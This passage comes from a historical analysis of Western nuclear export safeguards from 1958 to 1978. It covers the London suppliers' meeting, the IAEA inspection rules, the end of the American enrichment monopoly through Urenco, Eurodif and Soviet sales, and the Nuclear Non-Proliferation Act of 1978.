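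Canadian officials had foreseen this in their 1958 paper, which is also close to direct evidence for the monopoly explanation. They thought that probably no recipient would accept safeguards voluntarily on principle. Some had accepted them, they wrote, "lacking any alternative means of obtaining nuclear materials". India, Sweden and France, by contrast, had cut back their nuclear programmes or started expensive production of their own to avoid buying material that came with safeguards. The officials expected that, over time, uncontrolled sources would multiply and every producer would face growing pressure to relax its terms.

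The Canadian Government was describing its customers' motives as a seller, and its officials were arguing for a particular policy. They also did not name the countries that had accepted the conditions because they had no alternative. But they were writing in secret to the Americans and British, who knew the same customers, and they had little reason to exaggerate how unpopular their own conditions were.

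They wanted light inspection. They compared a resident staff of inspectors, which might limit undetected diversion to 2 or 3%, with regular audits and spot checks, which could not be sure of detecting diversion below 5 to 10%. A country diverting 5% of the plutonium from a reactor like NRX would need about 22 years to collect the 10 kg for a weapon. It would need only about 13 months with Canada's planned large power reactor, which would make 185 kg a year. Resident inspectors who held diversion to 2% would lengthen that to a little under three years.

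The officials nevertheless chose audits and spot checks, for two reasons. Inspectors could not stop a country determined to have weapons from seizing the plants and fuel on its territory. And once other sellers arrived, inspection would survive only if governments saw it as desirable in itself, which they would not do if it was a burden. Canada would therefore pay for the inspections, which it estimated would cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year, mostly for travel. In effect, the Canadians proposed to lighten the burden on buyers because they expected buyers to tolerate less of it as rival sellers appeared.

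### The London meeting of 1959

Officials from Australia, Canada, South Africa, Britain and the United States met in London from 26 February to 3 March 1959 to agree on terms. Their conclusions, recorded in *Five-Power Discussions* (1959), did not bind their governments. They first concluded that all Western suppliers had to apply safeguards of a common standard, both to make the safeguards reasonably effective and to keep suppliers that applied them from losing business to those that did not. Each of the five reserved the right to reconsider whether to apply safeguards to its own exports if the West could not establish this common standard.

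This right to reconsider served as a warning to other sellers, but it also showed how weak the front was, because a single important seller outside it could lead the rest to drop their conditions. The 1954 Act would have made it hard for the United States to do so, since it required the safeguards guaranty in American agreements, but Canada and South Africa had uranium to sell and could drop their conditions more easily.

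The five also thought it highly desirable that the Soviet Union apply comparable safeguards if it became a significant exporter to non-communist countries, because otherwise Western insistence on inspection would give the Soviets an advantage in the Cold War. The Soviet government claimed to supply its allies with "no strings attached". Besides helping Yugoslavia and Egypt, it had offered assistance to fourteen other countries outside the bloc, including Norway, Japan and Iraq. American officials had earlier asked whether it was interested in uniform safeguards and got an evasive answer.

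For the front to work, its members had to agree on which exports required safeguards. The five drew up a list of "trigger" items, which a supplier would sell only under an agreement that provided for them:

- natural uranium in any form, from ore concentrates to finished fuel
- enriched uranium, plutonium and other fissile material
- complete reactors
- equipment specially designed for enrichment

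Making fuel for another country or reprocessing its used fuel would also trigger safeguards, even if that country owned the material. The officials left out reactor components because most were standard industrial goods, but expected governments to stop manufacturers from shipping a whole reactor as a series of undeclared parts.

The suppliers could not agree about heavy water. It was easy to identify, had no use outside the nuclear industry and let a country make significant amounts of plutonium from a smaller load of natural uranium than any other moderator required. But the suppliers had no way to control the plants that produced it, and the IAEA's statute arguably did not cover it. South Africa was considering producing its own and reserved its position until it knew what Norway, India and Egypt would do.

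The other dispute was over reactor designs. Canada pointed out that an industrial country with its own uranium could buy a reactor design, build the reactor itself and avoid safeguards altogether. The British and American representatives replied that controlling exports of information was impractical. Their governments had already agreed in 1956 to declassify much of it. As a result, the suppliers' common terms largely failed to cover the most independent buyers, those with both industry and uranium.

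Small sales without safeguards could also have added up to enough uranium to run a reactor. Canadian and US officials suggested letting each supplier sell a country a total of 1.25 short tons without safeguards, in lots of no more than 250 pounds. They assumed eight potential suppliers, so a country could collect 10 short tons. They put the smallest fuel load for a natural-uranium reactor at 7 short tons. To gather that much, a buyer would have needed at least 56 purchases, and to use it in a reactor, it would have had to break its promise not to use the uranium as fuel. The officials also considered an alternative with a total limit of 7 short tons and a central register of sales.

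The amount of inspection was modest. The five privately agreed on the minimum number of annual visits they would accept, which depended on the reactor's thermal power. The last column of the table shows the estimated amount of plutonium the largest reactor in each group would make between visits. The estimates are based on a French reactor whose output, according to Lay's report, was 12 kg a year at 40 megawatts.

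| Thermal power of reactor | Minimum visits a year | Plutonium made between visits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 megawatts | 1 | about 3 kg |
| 10–40 megawatts | 3 | about 4 kg |
| 40–100 megawatts | 6 | about 5 kg |

Under the schedule, no reactor would make much more than 5 kg of plutonium between visits, which is the low end of OTA's estimate of the amount needed for a bomb. The officials did not give this as a reason for their numbers, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that fairly infrequent visits could make it risky to divert a bomb's worth of plutonium from a single reactor of this size.

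The five also tried to make inspection easier to accept. They wanted to present it as a joint duty of buyer and seller, hand it to an international body wherever possible, and send inspectors whose technical advice would make them welcome. The recipient would pay only for keeping accounts and writing reports, most of which it needed anyway. The officials did not expect the system to be foolproof, but they hoped it would give East and West time to agree on wider controls.

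### France stays outside

The London officials wanted to approach France before the other Euratom countries. By mid-1959 every major uranium producer in the non-communist world except France had indicated it would join a common front if all the others did, though none had made a commitment. France supported the kind of procedures the others wanted the IAEA to adopt, but it would not promise to apply safeguards to its own sales.

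France could vote for IAEA rules without limiting its own trade, because they applied to projects that the agency assisted and to countries that asked for its inspectors. A common front, by contrast, would have bound France as a seller and made it harder for France to obtain uninspected uranium for its weapons programme. France had already shown in its talks with Canada that it considered inspection a burden. As the only major producer outside the front, it could also hope to win customers whom the others turned away. The surviving American and British-led records are not enough to establish how much each motive mattered, but all of them gave France reason to stay out.

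The other sellers' offers were conditional, so the French refusal could have ended the attempt. It did not do so at once, and the sellers kept meeting as the Western Suppliers Group, a forerunner of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The NRC's *Memorandum forwarding declassified National Security Information documents for placement in the PDR* (2000), an index of declassified papers, lists a report on a meeting of Western suppliers in Paris in June 1961 and two American memoranda from later that year on sales of natural uranium without safeguards. The memoranda suggest that the subject was still causing trouble.

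South African exports show how a buyer could use the gap. In 1962 and 1963, Fischer records, Israel and South Africa notified the IAEA of deliveries of ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel. Israel promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but nobody placed it under safeguards. Ten tonnes of oxide contain roughly 8.5 tonnes of uranium, well over the 7 short tons (6.4 tonnes) that the London officials considered enough to start a natural-uranium reactor. South Africa had been one of the five governments in London. Israel's 1955 agreement with the United States gave the Americans no right to check what happened to South African uranium.

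### One standard at the IAEA

Suppliers would not bind themselves to one another, but they could still refer to the same rules. The IAEA was the obvious body to write them, but India and the Soviet Union resisted. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division. The agency's Board of Governors rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6.

Canada and Japan then gave the board a specific case to decide. Canada donated three tons of natural uranium through the IAEA for a Japanese research reactor, to bring the safeguards clauses of the agency's statute into use. In January 1959 the board approved special arrangements for that reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The argument took several days, and repeating it for every shipment would have been impractical, so the agency's staff began to draft general rules.

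The State Department described the opposition to these rules in an instruction to its embassies, *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960). Soviet bloc delegates called the proposed system too onerous, scientifically doubtful and unfair to less developed countries, since only they would be inspected. They preferred separate measures for each project. India made much the same case and said it would accept a system that applied equally to every country. It also argued that uranium ore and nuclear equipment were now ordinary commercial goods and needed no safeguards. If the board had accepted that argument, it would have exempted the goods that allowed a country to do without American fuel.

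Fischer, who worked at the IAEA, gives another reason for the Soviet attitude. Once the United States had let Euratom inspect itself, IAEA inspectors would have no access to West Germany, whose nuclear industry worried Moscow most. The Soviet Union therefore had little to gain from strengthening IAEA safeguards, and it could please India and other critics by opposing them. The American concession to Euratom had made it harder to reach agreement with a potential rival seller.

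In the spring of 1960 the board provisionally approved the draft by 16 votes to none. France was among the 16, while three Soviet bloc members, India and Ceylon abstained. The board gave its final approval on 31 January 1961. The rules covered reactors of less than 100 thermal megawatts and were lenient towards small programmes:

- A country could receive up to two tonnes of natural uranium, or enriched fuel that counted as equivalent, before safeguards applied.
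- Between two and ten tonnes, it had to submit one routine report a year and would receive no routine inspections.
- Reactors of less than three megawatts, up to a national total of six, were exempt if their fuel did not come from the IAEA.

The final rules were weaker than the US proposal, which would have put every reactor under at least nominal safeguards. That June the board adopted separate rules for inspectors, which allowed a government to reject individual inspectors and normally guaranteed it a week's notice of a visit. Fischer recalls that many governments were shocked by the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced research and industry.

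A common standard was worth some loss of strictness to suppliers. The London officials had drafted a clause under which buyer and seller would ask an international body, rather than the supplier's own staff, to carry out the inspections. Any Western seller could now use such a clause and cite rules that 16 governments had voted for. Sellers who used it could no longer win a sale by offering more lenient inspectors, but the rules could not oblige any seller to use it.

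### Coercion or persuasion

Japan had offered as early as September 1958 to let the IAEA take over inspection under its agreement with the United States. American officials saw several advantages in such transfers. Other countries might believe an international body's findings more readily than a supplier's, and the IAEA's staff would gain experience that could be useful under a disarmament agreement. The main objection was that many countries plainly disliked the idea and might turn to sellers who required less inspection.

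From 1961 to 1963 the Kennedy administration debated how hard to push for safeguards. An advisory committee under Henry Smyth, the American representative at the IAEA, reported to the State Department in May 1962. The U.S. Congress' *International Atomic Energy Agency*, the record of a hearing on the committee's work, shows that the government had to decide soon whether the IAEA or its own agreements would be the main channel for safeguards abroad, because nuclear power was close to being economically attractive in several regions and the government was already discussing a power agreement with India.

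The argument for coercion rested on American leverage. Other countries still depended on the United States for nuclear supplies, and many of their agreements were due for amendment, which gave Washington a chance to demand new terms. This leverage would grow as more utilities bought American power reactors.

The argument for persuading the partners was that the United States could lose its leverage by using it. Almost all of them objected strongly to the change, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, whereas an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. Threatening their fuel supply would confirm the fear of dependence that already made natural-uranium reactors attractive. Washington also needed their votes and goodwill at the IAEA, where the new rules had little authority unless governments chose to support them.

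The administration decided to generally rely on persuasion. But Fischer writes that the United States decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended agreements, except those with Euratom, and that Britain followed. The two accounts are probably compatible, since Washington did not cut off fuel under existing agreements to force a transfer to IAEA safeguards, but a partner that wanted to extend or enlarge its agreement had to accept IAEA inspectors.

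The Soviet Union removed one of the obstacles at a board meeting in June 1963, when its representative, Vassily Emelyanov, supported extending the rules to reactors of any size. He told surprised colleagues that his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the main cause of the shift was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis and regret at having helped China towards a bomb may also have contributed. Soviet support for IAEA rules deprived India of its most powerful ally and made it less likely that buyers could play the two blocs against each other over inspection, though it did not commit Moscow to inspecting everything it exported. In 1965 the board unanimously adopted a new, clearer set of rules.

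The transfers followed quickly. On 23 September 1963 the United States, Japan and the IAEA agreed to place all American-supplied nuclear plants and fuel in Japan under IAEA safeguards, including two large reactors and eleven smaller installations. That month Britain and Japan told the agency that they would do likewise, which would cover the British power station. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later heard that six countries had amended their agreements with the United States in a single year to permit transfers. The committee was then considering a similar change for Israel as part of extending that country's agreement to 1975. Canada also adopted a policy of transferring its inspections and, according to the IAEA, began with Japan.

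These transfers are better evidence of American leverage than the first research agreements. In the 1950s, most governments accepted a light burden that they might have tolerated from any seller. With the transfers, they openly objected to a specific change and received little new in return, but still accepted it. Fischer attributes this to their need for American supplies and to the timing of the renewals. Japan is the exception, since it volunteered before anyone pressed it. The extra burden may still have been fairly small, because the partners were already under inspection and only the inspector was changing.

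India had prepared to do without American fuel, and it had fought the IAEA's safeguards rules since 1958. Yet it did not object in February 1963 when the board extended them to large reactors. Fischer suggests that this may be because India was then arranging to buy power reactors from both the United States and Canada. The Canadian reactor would run on natural uranium, as CIRUS did, but this time Canada wanted safeguards. India could still avoid American fuel by buying from Canada, but it could no longer avoid inspection that way.

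## The end of the enrichment monopoly, 1964–1981

By the early 1970s few buyers still wanted a reactor that ran on natural uranium. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported in early 1975 that more than 90% of the world's power reactors would rely on enriched uranium in that decade. That figure covers domestic reactors as well as exports, and the remainder included Britain's own graphite-moderated stations, so enriched fuel was probably even more dominant in export markets. The light-water reactor had become the predominant type, though Canada still offered its heavy-water reactor. Britain and France, which had once competed with the American design, were now asking for American fuel. By June 1974 France alone had asked the AEC to enrich uranium for eight reactors.

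No other country was selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. The AEC had contracts to fuel 99 foreign reactors, totaling 68,000 megawatts, and requests to fuel another 78. In the year to June 1974, foreign customers paid it $381 million, more than twice what American utilities paid, although $270 million of that was an advance purchase by Japan. With so many utilities tied to light-water reactors, the United States should have had more leverage over inspection than ever.

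### Two plants built for bombs

Britain and France had enrichment plants, but they had built them to make weapons material. Capenhurst, in north-west England, began producing highly enriched uranium between 1954 and 1957, according to SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, another chapter of Krass's book. *URENCO's Role In The Nuclear Fuel Chain*, a report by Bannink, Diehl and Mariotte for two anti-nuclear groups, put the plant's capacity at about 400,000 SWU a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 SWU a year, so Capenhurst could have refuelled only about four. The three American plants had a capacity of about 17 million SWU a year after their expansion in the 1950s.

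France tried repeatedly to find partners for an enrichment plant of its own. In late 1954 it asked Britain for help, but the United States objected, citing the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which Washington and London had promised not to share atomic information with others without each other's consent. Washington had itself already ended the cooperation that the agreement provided for. After the plan for a joint European plant faltered, the French, West German and Italian defence ministers agreed on a smaller scheme. General de Gaulle rejected it when he came to power in 1958 because he did not want to bring West Germany closer to nuclear weapons.

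In 1960 France decided to build an enrichment plant on its own at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley. The United States opposed the project and had hinted several times since 1958 that it might eventually supply uranium-235 for French weapons. The plant started up in stages between 1964 and 1967, and its highly enriched uranium went into the hydrogen bomb that France exploded in 1968.

Neither plant gave foreign utilities an alternative to American fuel. When West Germany and Italy again proposed a common European plant in 1966, Britain and France refused to let the Germans see their diffusion technology. Britain offered West Germany a purely commercial share in an enlarged Capenhurst, but the Germans were not interested. As late as 1975, GAO found that Britain and France had only enough capacity for their own needs.

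### The order book closes

Until 1973 a foreign utility could sign an American enrichment contract about a year before it needed the fuel. In May of that year the AEC changed its terms to make demand easier to predict. Customers now had to sign eight years before the first delivery and commit to at least ten years of supply. They would pay whatever the AEC charged at delivery. In early 1975 the charge was $42.10 per SWU, and the AEC planned to raise it by 2% every six months. The AEC had little freedom to hold its prices down, because since 1971 the law had required those prices to recover the government's costs (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth 1983, *Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office).

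Under a transitional rule, utilities that needed their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. The Japanese applied early, with 24 requests by the end of April. Europeans held back, according to GAO, for three reasons: Europe's own enrichment ventures were taking shape, utilities wanted to be free to buy from them, and few utilities had firm plans for power stations that would need fuel in those years. At the end of May the AEC's Brussels office expected European requests for only seven reactors. By the deadline a month later, the AEC had received 33.

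GAO could not fully explain the rush but suggested several causes. The oil crisis that began in 1973 had led France and other countries to speed up their nuclear programmes, and France now needed more fuel than its planned European plant would supply. France may also have been reluctant to buy more from the Soviet Union. One of the European ventures had also fallen about a year behind schedule. The oil crisis gave European governments a reason to want their own enrichment, but it also led them to turn back to the United States until they had it.

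The AEC did not have enough enrichment capacity to meet demand. Its plants could fuel reactors totalling about 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if it fed in more natural uranium and did less enrichment work on each kilogram. Existing contracts and pending requests came to 364,000 megawatts. On 9 June 1974 the AEC stopped signing long-term contracts. It made an exception for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel. Those contracts would lapse unless the three governments concluded new agreements for cooperation with the United States.

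In August the AEC announced how it would share out what remained. All 15 American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones received standard contracts. The other 45 received conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved reusing plutonium as reactor fuel. The AEC estimated that plutonium could free enough enriched uranium for about 44,000 megawatts, almost exactly the shortfall. It was therefore planning to meet its commitments by bringing plutonium, the material that most needed safeguards, into commercial use. The Environmental Protection Agency soon recommended delaying plutonium reuse until adequate safeguards existed. Nixon promised that the United States would supply the 45 customers in any case, but GAO could not see where the fuel would come from in the long run.

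The AEC also departed from its rule of serving customers in the order they applied. Under that rule, Western Europe would have received one standard contract out of the 33 it wanted, and Japan 25 out of 27. To reduce the imbalance, the AEC moved five contracts from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain. It then took no new orders for four years.

In 1972 the AEC and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy agreed that private companies would build the next enrichment plants, but by early 1975 no company had made a firm commitment. The only consortium planning a diffusion plant had estimated the cost at $3 billion, and two of its three members had withdrawn, mainly for financial reasons. As much as 60% of the output might go abroad, so the remaining company looked for sponsors in Japan, West Germany, France and Iran. Japan and Iran were never enthusiastic, because other suppliers were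 emerging. Even with funding, a new plant would have taken about eight years to build.

The United States also offered to help Western Europe build a jointly owned plant with American diffusion technology, which it had withheld in the 1950s partly to keep buyers dependent on its fuel. SIPRI writes that the offer came only once Europeans were well on the way to independent plants and the Soviet Union had broken the American monopoly. The Europeans were sceptical, and disagreements within the US government ended the plan.

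The closure reduced American leverage before any European plant had opened, because an offer from an unreliable seller is worth less to a buyer. Suppose, in the invented units used earlier, that fear of a future refusal lowers the value of American fuel from 100 to 85, and that plans for European plants raise the value of the next-best option from 60 to 70. The largest burden the buyer will accept then falls from 40 to 15. The effect was more drastic for a utility that wanted a new contract in late 1974, because the United States had nothing to offer in return for inspection. GAO warned that the United States might lose the influence over other countries' nuclear policies that came with being the dominant supplier.

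### Soviet enrichment for Western customers

The Soviet Union first broke the monopoly in 1971, three years before the closure, when it agreed to enrich uranium for the French atomic energy commission. *History of the Company*, by TENEX, the state trading firm that made the sale, dates the contract to May, while Bannink and colleagues date it to March. Deliveries began in 1973, according to *The Soviet uranium industry and exports of nuclear materials and services*. France already had nuclear weapons and a plant that could make more material for them, so its choice of supplier is weak evidence about whether the Soviet Union attracted customers by asking for less inspection.

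Other customers followed. The best list is in Levin and Blumkin's *Enrichment Supply and Technology Outside the United States* (1977). Levin and Blumkin worked for Union Carbide, a contractor to the American enrichment programme, and took their figures from press reports and other published sources. They counted Soviet contracts with nine West European countries totalling about 23.5 million SWU, for delivery between 1976 and 1990. West Germany had ordered the most (6.2 million), followed by Spain (5.1 million), Italy (3.9 million) and France (3.5 million). Spread evenly over the period, this is about 1.6 million SWU a year, enough to refuel sixteen large reactors.

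The Soviet Union charged about 5% less than the United States and offered terms that customers considered more flexible. Like the AEC, it sold enrichment as a service, so customers supplied natural uranium and got it back enriched. It never revealed the capacity of its plants, so Levin and Blumkin could report only that prospective buyers expected it to have up to 3 million SWU a year to sell abroad.

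Levin and Blumkin's list gives quantities and dates but not safeguards terms, so Moscow's requirements must be inferred from other evidence. The Soviet Union required its socialist allies to return used fuel made from Soviet-supplied uranium, which prevented them from keeping the plutonium, but SIPRI notes that it did not ask this of West European customers. American regulators cited in GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1989) named Finland as the only country outside the Eastern bloc that had to return its used fuel. A Western utility that bought from the Soviet Union could therefore avoid the control over reprocessing that came with American fuel.

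Inspection was harder to avoid. About two-thirds of the enrichment in these contracts was for Belgium, Britain, France, Italy and West Germany, all members of Euratom. Euratom's treaty put civil nuclear material in member states under its own inspectors, whoever had enriched it. The country that supplied the uranium could also impose obligations. Canada's standard safeguards clause, for example, covered material derived from Canadian uranium, so sending that uranium to a Soviet plant should not have freed the buyer from the clause.

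That leaves Austria, Finland, Spain and Sweden, where Soviet terms could have made more difference. The Soviet Union had supported IAEA safeguards since 1963, and in 1975 it joined the main Western exporters in talks in London on common export conditions. In 1976 the group agreed on guidelines that called for safeguards on the nuclear materials and facilities its members exported. The guidelines were only a gentlemen's agreement, and the Soviet Union had already signed many of its contracts. But by agreeing to them, the Soviet Union gave the West the kind of undertaking that the five suppliers had hoped for in 1959.

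### Urenco and Eurodif

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been developing centrifuges since the late 1950s. In 1960 the AEC classified its own centrifuge research, because the technology could help countries build weapons, and asked the three countries to do the same. In late 1968 the three governments decided to combine their work. They signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, according to WISE, one of the groups behind the Bannink report. The treaty led to Urenco, a company that would sell enrichment from plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England.

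Urenco started small, with two pilot plants at Almelo, each with a capacity of 25,000 SWU a year, and one at Capenhurst with a capacity of 14,000. These supplied its first commercial delivery in September 1975, and larger plants opened at both sites in 1977. In early 1977 it still hoped to reach 10 million SWU a year by 1985, but by 1983 it had only about 1 million. Its first customers were utilities in the three member countries. By the start of 1977 it had also sold about 3.4 million SWU to customers elsewhere, more than half to Brazil for delivery from 1984.

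Urenco's plants were inspected more closely than those of the United States, the supplier it was challenging. Euratom inspected them, and from 1977 the IAEA checked Euratom's work. SIPRI notes that by 1980 these inspections were the only practical experience of safeguarding an enrichment plant, since no diffusion plant in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or France had ever been open to inspectors. Urenco's customers in its three partner countries were also under Euratom safeguards.

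For sales elsewhere, a joint committee of the three governments decided on safeguards. Because each government had a veto, a buyer such as Brazil needed the consent of the strictest and could not get easier terms by winning over the most lenient. The committee may still have asked for less than Washington would have. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants, to Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States pressed both countries, without success, to drop the enrichment and reprocessing plants.

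France preferred the diffusion process it already knew. In 1972 it formed a study group called Eurodif, which included the three Urenco countries until they left in May 1973. Belgium, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden turned the group into a company later that year, and in July 1974 the company began building a plant at Tricastin, near Pierrelatte. Sweden then withdrew, and Iran took over its 10% share in 1975.

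A diffusion plant is economical only if it is very large and runs close to full capacity, so France needed its partners to help pay for the plant and to guarantee that they would buy its output. By early 1977 Eurodif had sold 97% of its output up to 1990. Member countries had bought most of it, but outsiders had bought about 11.5 million SWU, including 10 million for Japan. The plant produced its first fuel for sale in 1979 and reached its full capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year in about 1982.

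Euratom's rules covered the fuel that Eurodif sent to civil reactors in Belgium, France and Italy, but they did not apply to Spain, Iran, Japan or Switzerland. For those customers, the 1976 guidelines are again the best indication of what France would require, since they committed it to safeguards on the materials it exported. This was a notable change, as France had refused to join the other uranium sellers in 1959. But along with West Germany and Japan, France resisted American and Soviet demands in London for tighter controls, and in 1975 and 1976 it contracted to build reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan.

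### What buyers were paying for

In 1957 five European governments turned down a joint plant because its fuel would have cost more than twice as much as American fuel. In early 1975 Urenco was asking about $100 per SWU, against the AEC's $42.10. Eurodif's price for outsiders was also about $100 at the end of 1976. The European premium was as large as before, but this time European and Japanese buyers were willing to pay it.

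Some of them may have expected the American price to catch up. It rose steeply, to $110 per SWU by March 1981. But according to Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, Eurodif was by then charging about $180, and it did not undercut the Americans until 1982, with help from a falling franc. For a reactor that needed 100,000 SWU a year, the $70 gap in early 1981 came to $7 million a year. If the reactor ran 70% of the time, this added about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. American households paid nearly seven cents per kilowatt-hour in 1982, so the extra cost was small for a utility that might otherwise have had no fuel.

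Most of the evidence suggests that buyers paid the premium for security of supply rather than for freedom from American inspectors. Levin and Blumkin thought that countries wanted their own enrichment mainly to be sure of getting fuel, though a few hoped to earn more from their uranium ore or cheap electricity. GAO attributed European behaviour in 1974 to capacity, timing and the length of contracts. Many of the same countries also applied for American contracts, which a government trying to escape American conditions would have avoided. Utilities in the Euratom countries stayed under Euratom inspection whatever they bought, so changing supplier would have gained them little.

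These sources are limited because American agencies and contractors were explaining why they had lost customers, and governments that wanted to avoid inspection would have had good reason not to say so. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth list one political motive, a growing objection to American restrictions in the years before the US non-proliferation law of 1978. But those restrictions went beyond inspection. The most contentious gave Washington a say in whether a country could reprocess its used fuel, and a government could object to that while accepting inspectors.

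The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, the first Soviet contract followed in 1971 and the Eurodif group formed in 1972. These steps came before the new contract terms, the oil crisis and the closed order book, so those later events cannot explain why the rivals first appeared. SIPRI attributes the European ventures mainly to a wish for independent fuel supplies and to the good commercial prospects of enrichment in the early 1970s. The events of 1973 and 1974 then brought the new sellers customers and gave governments a stronger reason to pay for large plants.

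Pierrelatte is the exception. France wanted highly enriched uranium for a hydrogen bomb and could not have used material covered by a peaceful-use guarantee. The customers of Eurodif and Urenco wanted reactor fuel and were willing to pay roughly twice the American price to buy it from a supplier they partly owned, or at least one other than the United States.

### How far the American share fell

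Some estimates of the American share measure capacity (what a supplier's plants could produce in a year), while others measure contracts (what customers have agreed to buy) or deliveries (what they receive). Some sources leave out Soviet capacity, and others include only the part available for export. The CIA's *Nuclear Energy* (1977) credited the United States with almost all of the world's capacity, which can be true only if it left out the Soviet plants. The Christian Science Monitor's *Enriching uranium for nuclear fuel* gave figures for January 1981 that include a Soviet share. The table's 1983 percentages are calculated from Mahrenholz and Quasebarth's figures, and the production row relies on their assumption that foreign plants ran at 85% of capacity.

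| Date | What the figures measure | United States | Eurodif and Urenco | Soviet Union | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–79 | Supply to non-communist countries, including the US | 70–100% | – | – | Mahrenholz and Quasebarth |
| 1975 | Enriched uranium imported by the nine European Community countries | – | – | 8.8% | Bannink and colleagues |
| August 1977 | Capacity, apparently without Soviet plants | almost all | – | – | CIA |
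| January 1981 | Capacity, with a Soviet share | about two-thirds | nearly one-third | 7% | The Christian Science Monitor |
| End of 1982 | Supply to non-communist countries outside the US | under 60% | – | – | Mahrenholz and Quasebarth |
| 1983 | Capacity, with Soviet exports only | 65% | 28% | 7% | Mahrenholz and Quasebarth |
| 1983 | Expected production, with Soviet exports only | 44% | 45% | 11% | Mahrenholz and Quasebarth |

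The newspaper's three shares for January 1981 add up to slightly more than 100%, so "nearly one-third" was probably closer to the 28% of 1983. Its Soviet figure almost certainly covers only exports. The newspaper gave the Soviet Union 7% of a world capacity of 30 million SWU, or about 2 million SWU, which matches Levin and Blumkin's estimate of what the Soviet Union would have available to sell abroad by the end of 1980. Including Soviet domestic capacity would make the American share smaller. Bannink and colleagues put total Soviet capacity at 10 million SWU in 1992, and Russia later became one of the largest sellers.

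Supply contracts changed more slowly than enrichment capacity. At 100,000 SWU a year for each 1,000 megawatts, the foreign reactors that the AEC had agreed to fuel by June 1974 would need about 6.8 million SWU a year, more than four times the average of the Soviet contracts that Levin and Blumkin counted. American plants therefore kept supplying most foreign reactors for years after the first rival sale, and GAO found in November 1977 that they still did.

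In Western Europe the change may have come faster. According to the NZPA news agency report *Soviets' $200M nuclear business*, Joseph Nye, a senior State Department official, told a Senate subcommittee in May 1977 that two-thirds of the uranium fuelling West European power stations was enriched in Soviet plants. This is hard to reconcile with a Soviet share of 8.8% two years earlier. Large Soviet contracts with West Germany and Italy began in 1976, so the share must have grown, and American fuel could still have dominated in Japan and elsewhere. But Nye's figure is uncorroborated, and two-thirds seems high.

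Capacity is also a poor measure of leverage, because a plant's output may already be sold. In 1977 the European plants had little to offer a new customer. Eurodif had sold nearly all its output to 1990, and Urenco had committed everything it expected to produce by 1982 or 1983. A government that quarrelled with Washington over inspection would have had to turn to the Soviet Union or wait several years for a European plant to expand.

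By the early 1980s the shortage had become a glut. In January 1981 the world's enrichment plants could produce about twice as much as customers needed, because many of the reactors planned in 1974 were late or cancelled. The United States expected to use little more than a third of its capacity in 1983. Utilities that had promised to buy more than they could use were reselling the surplus, and a few American utilities bought some of it. Three West German companies had already moved an order for 3.2 million SWU from the United States to Urenco. The United States had reopened its order book in 1978, but over the next five years it won only three new contracts, all for reactors planned in Egypt.

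## Stricter US terms and fuel cut-offs, 1974–1993

In May 1974, a few weeks before the AEC stopped taking orders, India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in CIRUS, the research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, and separated it in its own plant, which was also closed to inspectors. Until then, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), the United States had relied mainly on political commitments and inspection. Afterwards it also tried to keep other countries from acquiring the means to make bomb material.

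Congress acted first through foreign aid, voting in 1975 and 1976 to cut off certain funds to countries that traded in reprocessing equipment, or in enrichment equipment without safeguards. In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, hoping that other countries would follow, and reaffirmed the ban on exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. In March 1978 he signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which the House had passed by 411 votes to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 3.

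By then Urenco was selling enriched uranium, Eurodif was a year from production and Soviet deliveries were well under way. Buyers had more alternatives than in 1970 and would be less willing to accept the further conditions Washington was about to ask for.

### What the 1978 Act required

The older agreements let inspectors follow only American material and the reactors that used it. Under the Act, a country without nuclear weapons could receive American nuclear exports after 10 March 1980 only if the IAEA was safeguarding all its nuclear activities at the time of export, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had already promised to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work under the treaty, in force since 1970. The new condition was a problem for countries outside the treaty, including India, South Africa, Brazil,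 Argentina and Israel.

The Act also required importers to give the United States a veto over the reprocessing of used American-supplied fuel, a veto that most existing agreements already included. New agreements had to extend it to any fuel used in an American-supplied reactor. Under such an agreement, a utility with a Westinghouse reactor could not escape American control over its plutonium by buying enrichment from Urenco or the Soviet Union. New agreements also had to let the United States demand its exports back from a country that exploded a nuclear device or broke its agreement with the IAEA.

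Finally, the president had to try to renegotiate existing agreements to match, and to "vigorously seek" to apply the new terms to goods already delivered. Congress set no deadline for this and no penalty for most countries that refused. But Euratom's agreements of 1958 to 1960 gave the United States no general veto over reprocessing, so the Act would stop exports to its members unless Euratom agreed within a month to renegotiate.

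Much of the opposition to the Act concerned the reprocessing veto rather than inspection. West Germany and Japan had accepted inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work. But they still objected strongly to the Act because they wanted plutonium for breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. Their resistance is therefore poor evidence that buyers with alternatives reject inspection.

### What Washington offered in return

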